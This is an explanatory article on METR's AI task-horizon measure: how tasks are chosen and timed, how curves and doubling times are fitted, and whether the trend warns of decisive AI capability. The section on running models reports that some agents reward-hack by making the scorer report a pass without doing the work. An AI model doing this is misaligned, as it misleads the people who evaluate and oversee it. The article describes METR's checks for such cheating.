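# Task-horizon trends as an early warning of decisive AI capability

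## What the trend is supposed to warn of

An AI agent's task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled human needs for the same task. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, and carry out an assignment over many steps. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's chart of horizons against release dates has since become one of the best known in AI. Some readers take the rising line as an early warning that AI is approaching a capability that would give its holder a decisive advantage over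 rivals, and they think the line shows roughly how close that point is.

### What a task horizon is

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds in about half of its attempts at software tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour. It does better on ten-minute tasks and worse on tasks that take a day. METR estimates this horizon by timing skilled people on a fixed set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks and fitting a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa et al., puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, at around 50 minutes. METR's shorter announcement of the same title adds that the models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks of more than about four hours.

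In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, describes some of these tasks. Guessing from the file names which file holds a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longer tasks is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) are in scrambled order, and an engineer needs roughly eight hours to do it decently.

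The 50% success rate is an average, and success varies a good deal from task to task. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

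A horizon of one hour refers to tasks that take a human an hour, but many people take it to mean that an AI can work unattended for an hour. Even a New York Times article about the chart, which The Indian Express reprinted in April 2026, introduces it as showing how long agents "could work before getting stuck". A note for METR (2026) corrects this error. It defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that the model is usually much faster than the human when it succeeds. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. Conversely, an agent could run for a week through thousands of small, separate chores and still have a horizon of minutes, since METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

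A one-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over all their one-hour jobs. The same note points out that some work is worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. And the people METR timed had little prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, so someone who knew the project well might need much less than an hour for the same work.

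### Superweapon or general-purpose technology

An AI capability is decisive if it lets its holder overpower or dictate to rivals before they can respond. A large lead is not decisive by itself. If one country's firms could write software at half everyone else's cost, that country would grow richer, but its rivals would have years to copy the method, buy the product or find allies.

Some people think of advanced AI as a kind of superweapon: once it passes a certain threshold, whoever has it first can impose terms on everyone else. They compare it to the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949, although the Soviet Union conceded little in those years. They mostly expect the jump in power to come from AI models that can do AI research. Such models would help build better models, which would speed up the research further, until a lead of a few months became too large for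 anyone to close. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster on METR's technical staff, gives a version of this warning in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She expects systems produced this way to develop novel weapons very quickly and to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her claim is about what the AI systems could do, and it takes a further assumption, that a government or company could control them, to conclude that their owner would hold a decisive capability. Mother Jones also reports that critics dispute many of the premises, and that even most people who share the worry think such dangers are years away rather than months.

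Others see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose power comes from gradual spread through many uses rather than from one sudden advantage. American cities had central power stations in the 1880s, but manufacturers got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around electric motors. A country could gain a lot by adopting electricity early and widely, but it could not have used electricity to disarm its neighbours overnight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) contrasts that essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff. The two camps also tend to follow different measures. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who think AI is a normal technology,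 including himself, prefer market indicators, whereas the critic he is answering cites METR's trend.

A task horizon that doubles every few months could mean that AI is approaching a threshold of decisive capability, or that it is a steadily improving tool that firms will need decades to absorb.

### Why the warning has to come early

A strategist who takes the superweapon view seriously can race for the capability, seek an agreement with rivals, or hold back and press others to do the same. All of these are choices to make before the capability exists. Racing means ordering chips, data centres and power plants years ahead. While nobody knows who will get there first, each side has some reason to accept limits that bind everyone. Once one side can dictate terms, it no longer needs an agreement and the others have little to offer. A company that wants to hold back has to do so before it trains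 the model, because a thief can copy a trained one.

Company and political leaders are already debating these choices. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after several hacking incidents involving autonomous agents in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

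A government that mistakes ordinary progress for the approach of a decisive capability may start the race it feared, or needlessly give up years of benefits. If it misses the approach of a real one, it loses the chance to decide how to respond.

The faster the trend, the less notice it could give. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is more than four years. At one every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it is about two and a half years. Governments have often taken longer than that to negotiate a single arms-control treaty.

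### Four tests for a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that changes reliably before an event, early enough for people to act. A familiar example is the yield curve, which shows how interest rates on government bonds vary with the length of the loan. Normally a government pays more to borrow for ten years than for three months. When investors expect a recession, they also expect the central bank to cut rates, so they buy long-term bonds to lock in current yields. Their buying pushes long-term rates below short-term ones, which economists call an inversion. In the United States, the curve has inverted before every recession since the late 1960s, typically six months to two years ahead.

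For the horizon trend to count as a leading indicator of decisive capability, it would have to pass four tests:

- Does it track the capability that matters?
- Does it move first?
- Does it seldom give false alarms?
- Can people read it in time?

The yield curve tracks the economy reasonably well, plausibly because bond prices reflect investors' expectations about it. The link between task horizons and decisive AI capability has more steps. Success on benchmark tasks has to carry over to real work, that work has to include AI research or something equally potent, and the results have to turn into power over rivals. Horizons could rise for years even if one of those steps failed.

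A measure can track an event closely and still be useless as a warning. Unemployment rises in recessions, but mostly after they have begun. METR's chart could also lag, because it covers only models that the public can use, and a company might already be speeding up its research with a model it hasn't released. METR's investigators found in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was doing this with a series of unreleased models.

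The yield curve has a good record, but it has given false alarms. It inverted in 1966, and the American economy slowed without falling into recession. It inverted again in 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years while the economy kept growing. Economists can at least debate its reliability using past cases. No one has ever built a decisive AI capability, so there are no past cases for testing the horizon trend. Any estimate of its false-alarm rate has to rely on lesser events, such as whether jumps in the chart have preceded jumps in what AI does in practice.

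A large part of the appeal of bond yields is that anyone can look them up on any trading day. By contrast, the committee that officially dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Task horizons are available later than bond yields but sooner than recession dates. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that it skips some models. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the set of tasks it was then using. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

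### How people already use the chart

Many people treat the chart as though it had passed these tests. METR offered the measure in 2025 as an aid to forecasting and risk management, and forecasters adopted it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the chart a bellwether, even though he thinks it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten human survival. He quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which considers the chart the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

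*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast, made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra extended the long-run trend to the end of the year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the pace had picked up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this one estimate did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating, when nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

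Investors also study the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up, according to the New York Times article, which describes AI companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the trend. The reporter thinks it may be "only a slight exaggeration" to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. That is an impression, and the chart's effect on share prices would be hard to separate from that of the models themselves.

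In politics, the chart has mostly supported the case for caution. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. They also cite the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped guide climate policy. They explain that the comparison is slightly generous, because carbon dioxide is a physical quantity and a horizon is a statistical estimate. Governments have had the figures since at least 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, and told policymakers that horizons had grown from about 40 minutes to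 over two hours between January and August of that year.

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark Derek Thompson repeats in his account of myths about the chart.

The most alarmed warnings of late 2026 drew heavily on an index of benchmark scores that does not include task horizons. METR used this index in its 5 November report on Anthropic to estimate that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, and Mother Jones identifies that report as the most influential new evidence behind the warnings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that governments should require AI labs to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

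## How a task horizon is measured

A task horizon is one point on the curve that METR fits to an agent's results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the later version of the paper that introduced the measure, describes in detail how METR arrives at the curve. The choice of point greatly affects the horizon. An agent that succeeds at 50% of tasks that take a person five hours may reach 80% only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

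### Choosing the tasks

The original suite, TH1.0, has 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 questions that take people between one and 30 seconds. In one, a person or model has to pick out the shell script from four files called run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. METR's staff wrote SWAA because the other two collections have almost no tasks shorter than a minute, and longer tasks are too hard for early models such as GPT-2, from 2019. They wrote the questions before seeing how any model did on them, so that the results couldn't influence the choice of questions.

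HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributes 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. One task, which took people 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from a few examples. A harder, eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

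The remaining seven tasks are open-ended machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), and METR counts each as eight hours long. In one, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour.

A computer program scores every task. Many tasks are scored pass or fail. For tasks scored by degree, METR sets a passing threshold, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. So an agent passes the fine-tuning task if it speeds up the script at least as much as an expert typically does in a working day. In his interview with Filan, Rein says METR concentrated on software partly because it is much easier to write code that checks a program than code that checks whether a short story is any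 good. The need for automatic scoring also makes the tasks unusually tidy.

METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, mainly by adding HCAST tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models, and these estimates generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The human times for those very long tasks are estimates.

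### Timing people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than others. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds to each attempt, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds. METR collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated them.

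When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For three people, this is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. If they take 30 minutes, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 95 minutes. The ordinary average is three hours and ten minutes, mostly because of the slowest person. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and because it predicts the success of AI models better than the ordinary average does.

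METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the failures. Working out how a person's chance of success grows with time would take far more attempts per task than METR could afford. And people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, lack of expertise, or a payment scheme that made it more profitable to give up early and move on to another task. The omission probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR also treats each resulting time as exact.

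Two tasks can take people the same amount of time but require different levels of expertise. Filan gave Rein the example that someone who knows how to multiply 67 by 34 on paper needs a couple of minutes, and someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need no longer, although far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. AI models already answer questions that only a few specialists can, but they struggle with mundane tasks that have many steps. He thinks the time a competent person needs more closely reflects the number of actions in a task, and so perhaps an agent's ability to keep working towards a goal, although he calls this speculative.

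### Running the models

METR turns a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results of each action back to it. METR first tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the agent on the real suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text the agent can process. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, and by August 2026 METR was using six runs.

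Some agents cheat, for example by making the scoring program report a pass when they haven't done the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the records of the runs for signs of it, partly with language models, and several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

The repeated runs give each agent a success rate on each task, such as five out of eight. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an observation by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs on a task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, they would have been unanimous in about 60% of cases. Tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent, and an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

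Some of the tasks are closely related. HCAST, for instance, has a family of crossword puzzles that differ in grid size, and an agent that can fill one grid can often fill the next. METR therefore divides the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task counts as a quarter of a stand-alone task, and the whole family counts as four.

### Fitting the curve

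METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task, and fits a logistic curve to them, which has the shape of a flattened S:

logit p(t) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. The logit for a one-minute task is a. The steepness of the curve is b, the amount the logit drops each time the task length doubles. METR's software fits each agent separately, finding the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

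Both horizons follow from the formula. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Then a = b log₂(t), and solving for t gives

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

At an 80% chance the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Solving again gives

80% horizon = 2^((a − 1.386)/b)

The second horizon is the first one multiplied by 2^(−1.386/b), so the steeper the curve (the larger b is), the closer the two horizons are.

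METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds. The odds are even at just under five hours and fall to 2 to 3 at just under ten.

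The curve is so shallow that Opus 4.5 should still succeed on about 33% of 16-hour tasks, which are more than three times as long as its 50% horizon. The curve reaches a 99% success rate only at about seven seconds, more than 11 doublings below that horizon. The seven-second figure extrapolates the curve beyond its data. At that length, the suite contains only SWAA questions, and far too few of them to distinguish a 99% success rate from 98% or 99.9%.

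The 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, had a much shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon was slightly longer, at 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 was better at long tasks but no more reliable on short ones. Among the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was typically one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

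The steepness of the fitted curve depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. A steep logistic curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks at practically 100%, which makes even one failure there almost impossible. Such failures therefore lead to a shallower fitted curve, which crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Without them, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

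The same note compares about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Giving all models the same steepness best predicted the results on held-out task families, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate b well for any one model. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's software made every curve slightly too shallow. The published figures for Opus 4.5 on the original suite predate the correction, so the true gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was probably somewhat smaller than in the example.

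The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the data to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises roughly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

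### Whether agents fail at a steady rate

The logistic curve describes how success varies with task length, but not why long tasks are harder. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in 2025, which Zhao summarises. Suppose that for each minute a task would take a human, an agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. This chance is called the hazard. If it is constant, the agent's success rate decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

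In this model the 80% horizon is always log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. There is no separate steepness to estimate, so one horizon determines all the others. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model and METR's logistic curve agree at 50% by construction, and diverge from there:

| Chance of success | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
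| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

On 16-hour tasks the order reverses, and a constant hazard implies a success rate of only 10% instead of 33%.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, a more flexible family, to METR's data. These curves have a shape parameter that equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is less than 1 if the hazard falls over time. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the human professionals. Ord concluded that an agent's hazard declines as it works through a task, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. That would make some sense if the riskiest part of a job is understanding it at the start.

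Such a curve can also arise without a falling hazard if the suite mixes easier and harder tasks. For example, suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is about 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. At 16 hours, the agent fails nearly all the tasks of the first kind, so almost all its successes come from the second. Someone who assumed that all the tasks were alike would instead conclude that the hazard had fallen steeply, because a constant hazard that gave 73% success at one hour would give less than 1% at 16 hours. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and demographers have known the problem for decades, since death rates in a population can level off with age merely because the frailest people have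 already died.

Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon on one of METR's logistic curves is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve can come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during a task, depending on how much the tasks differ from one another. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Timing more people or adding more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show which kind of hazard produced it.

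Repeated runs of the same task can be used to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once, since both involve two hours of risk. If the hazard falls, the second hour of the longer task is safer than the first, so the agent is more likely to pass that task once than the one-hour task twice. A rising hazard has the opposite effect. Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data, for 20 models on TH1.1 and about 30 on TH1.0, and found no model for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For the five most capable models on TH1.0, it pointed to a rising one.

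This second result is fragile. On TH1.1 it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. It also assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that tasks of different lengths vary equally in difficulty, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even if both hold, the hazard may not be rising within tasks. A task that takes people twice as long might simply be more than twice as hard for an AI. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut off at several points, which METR's suite doesn't allow. Zhao's paper is also a recent preprint with a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and reports checking it personally. The negative conclusion is safer because it follows from classical results in statistics and doesn't depend on the reanalysis.

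### Operations that must not fail

Some feared uses of a decisive capability would have to work the first time. A state that tried to disable a rival's nuclear forces with a cyberattack could hardly accept a 50% chance of success, since a failed attempt would reveal the plan and might provoke a war. Such an operation would also have many steps. If it had 20 and all of them had to succeed, a 95% chance of success at each step would give a 36% chance overall, and a 99% chance at each step would give 82%.

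For these operations the 50% horizon is a poor guide, and nobody knows how to convert it into a better one. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working month would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes if its curve were as shallow as that of Opus 4.5, but almost two and a half hours if its hazard were constant. The difference is a little more than five doublings. If horizons double every four months and the curves keep their shape, the two assumptions give dates about 21 months apart for when agents reach any given 99% horizon.

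The direction of the hazard would also affect what an operator could do about failures. If the hazard rises within a task because small errors accumulate, the operator could make the operation less likely to fail by handing the work to a fresh agent every hour. If it falls, handovers would make failure more likely, because each fresh agent starts where the hazard is highest. If the curve is shallow mainly because tasks differ, the agent is very reliable on some long tasks despite its lower average. An attacker who could identify those tasks might plan an operation around them, and would be much more dangerous than the 99% horizon suggests.

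### Whether 50% is too low a bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the usual chart leaves out the main problem with generative AI, its unreliability. He was responding to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose horizon METR had put at 16 hours or more. Some people said it had broken the chart, because METR was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. Marcus replied that this was true only at the "arbitrary 50% success level", and that there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He also pointed out that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody can say whether those horizons will keep growing.

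METR does not report a 99% horizon, mostly for practical reasons. It says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. The result would also be more sensitive to the choice of statistical method and to broken tasks. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time will have at most one failure in about 40% of batches of 100 attempts, so it will often look like a 99% agent. In a suite of 228 tasks, three with faulty scoring are enough to keep a perfect agent below 99%. Around 50%, an agent has plenty of both successes and failures, and a few bad tasks make less difference.

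METR also expects the horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. This is decent evidence about the 80% horizon, but Marcus is right that it is little evidence about 99%. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss that makes even the 80% figure look uncertain. Moss accounted for some tasks being harder for AI than others of the same length, and found that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task of a given length or to the average over all tasks of that length.

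It would be unfair to hold agents to a standard that people don't meet. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for their human professionals in the same way as for the models and got about an hour and a half, although METR paid the professionals for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up early to move on to the next payment. Still, a skilled person given an unfamiliar eight-hour task is far from certain to finish it.

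How much reliability an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure does. If a program can check the result, as in METR's own suite, a user can run the agent several times and keep whichever attempt passes. The runs are not independent. If they were, with a 50% chance of success each time, at least one of five attempts would pass 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and if it would never pass those, retries could get it past at most the other two-thirds.

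## How the doubling time is estimated and extrapolated

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line through the horizons of successive models. Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against the day its developer first announced it. They then use ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest squared distances from the points:

log₂(horizon) = c + r × (release date)

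The slope r is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/r days. A straight line on this scale means that horizons grow by the same factor every year. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, about one every six months. Including the models in between in the fit gives a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months.

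As Nguyen and Fithian note, a model's release date is not used to estimate its horizon, so the exponential growth is a finding and isn't built into the method.

### Which models count

METR wants the trend line to describe the best models available at each date, so it leaves out models that were already behind when they came out. By January 2026, METR had estimated horizons for 33 models on the original suite and counted 17 as state of the art. It left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, because that model came out the month after GPT-5 with a slightly shorter horizon (122 minutes against 138).

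Picking record-holders tends to select measurements that are a little too high, because when two models are equally good, the one with the luckier measurement is more likely to set a record. A bias of constant size would not change the slope, but measurement errors are much larger for recent models, which probably makes the line slightly too steep.

The oldest points have a different weakness. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the results at the original models' release dates. METR did not retest any model from before 2023 when it enlarged the suite in January 2026, so its full series for the new suite uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

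To see how much the slope depends on chance, Kwa and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times, first choosing task families, then tasks within them, then runs of each task. The doubling time was between 166 and 240 days in 95% of the resamples. They trust the slope more than any single horizon because the errors in the horizons are strongly correlated. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

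### How much the window matters

METR and its researchers have published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the years they cover. The last row of the table uses TH2, the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026.

| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1.0 | 207 days | 3.4 times | Kwa and colleagues |
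| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 before 2023 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | METR |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | METR |
| Up to November 2026 | TH2 | about 3.6 months | 10 times | Kinniment and colleagues |

The three figures from January 2026 come from the same announcement and largely the same measurements, yet the yearly growth factor is almost five times as large with a line starting in 2024 as with one starting in 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1 when it came out in November 2025, about five doublings short of one working month. AI would reach a one-month horizon in February 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in September 2027 at 131 days, and in July 2028 at 196 days.

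Some of the speed-up is probably real, and not just due to chance in which tasks METR chose. The 95% interval for the 131-day estimate (107 to 161 days) is entirely below the interval for the full series on the original suite (162 to 223 days).

The shortest windows are the least reliable because they contain so few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, so they said they had low confidence in the trend for those years. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days. After a few more model releases and the change of task suite, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update, put it at about three months.

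The November 2026 figure of 10 times a year comes from a different set of tasks than the earlier figure of 17, so the difference doesn't show that growth slowed. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days (about 3.6 months), which is also growth of about 10 times a year.

A longer window gives a steadier estimate, but only if the pace has not changed. Forecasters should prefer the recent figures to the long-run one if they think something lasting happened in 2024, but not if they think the last two years were a lucky streak. The data alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations, so forecasters also need a view about why horizons grow.

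### Large errors in the horizon, small errors in the date

Kwa and colleagues at METR have a good argument for taking the trend seriously even if the measured horizons are badly off. A tenfold error amounts to log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings. That shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and by about 12 months if they double every 3.6 months. The researchers conclude that even with a tenfold error, in less than a decade agents should be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

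The errors that ErnestScribbler could test are much smaller than that. He allowed for differences in people's speed, for tasks with few successful attempts, and for guessed times on tasks nobody had completed. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which brings dates forward by at most two months at that pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis.

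Someone who needs a warning should compare the error with the time left. In November 2025, the frontier was about five doublings short of a one-month horizon. If the measured horizon was ten times too short, frontier models had already covered two-thirds of that distance, whether the doubling time is seven months or 3.6. A faster trend makes the error smaller in months, but it shortens the time left in the same proportion.

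The argument also assumes that the error is about the same size along the whole line, and it fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose the longer tasks in the suite are less like real work, so that the horizon overstates what AI can do by an extra 20% with every measured doubling. Each measured doubling is then a real increase of only 1.67 times, or 0.74 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a real one of 4.9 months. AI would complete its tenth real doubling 13 months later than the chart implied, and its twentieth 26 months later. Because the delay would keep growing, no single correction would fix the forecast.

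METR's January 2026 revision shows how modest errors in measured horizons can change the slope of the trend line. On the enlarged task suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes are all far smaller than a factor of ten, but they lowered early points and raised a late one, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

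The software mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also changed the slope of the trend line, though much less. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. At the 89-day pace, horizons doubled roughly eight times from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, so a 20% cut at the end, about a third of a doubling, would lengthen the doubling time by only about 4%.

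Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as they lengthen from two to 30 minutes. The frontier time horizon crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Lee puts o1's horizon at about 40 minutes. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the measure rather than from faster progress. This can't explain the rise in 2025 from about 40 minutes to more than five hours, which is well above that range.

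Nobody has yet ruled out an error in METR's task times that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical professional more time than METR recorded, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. He has asked METR for the data to check this. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 and estimated the rest, so a bias in its estimates would mostly affect the longest time horizons.

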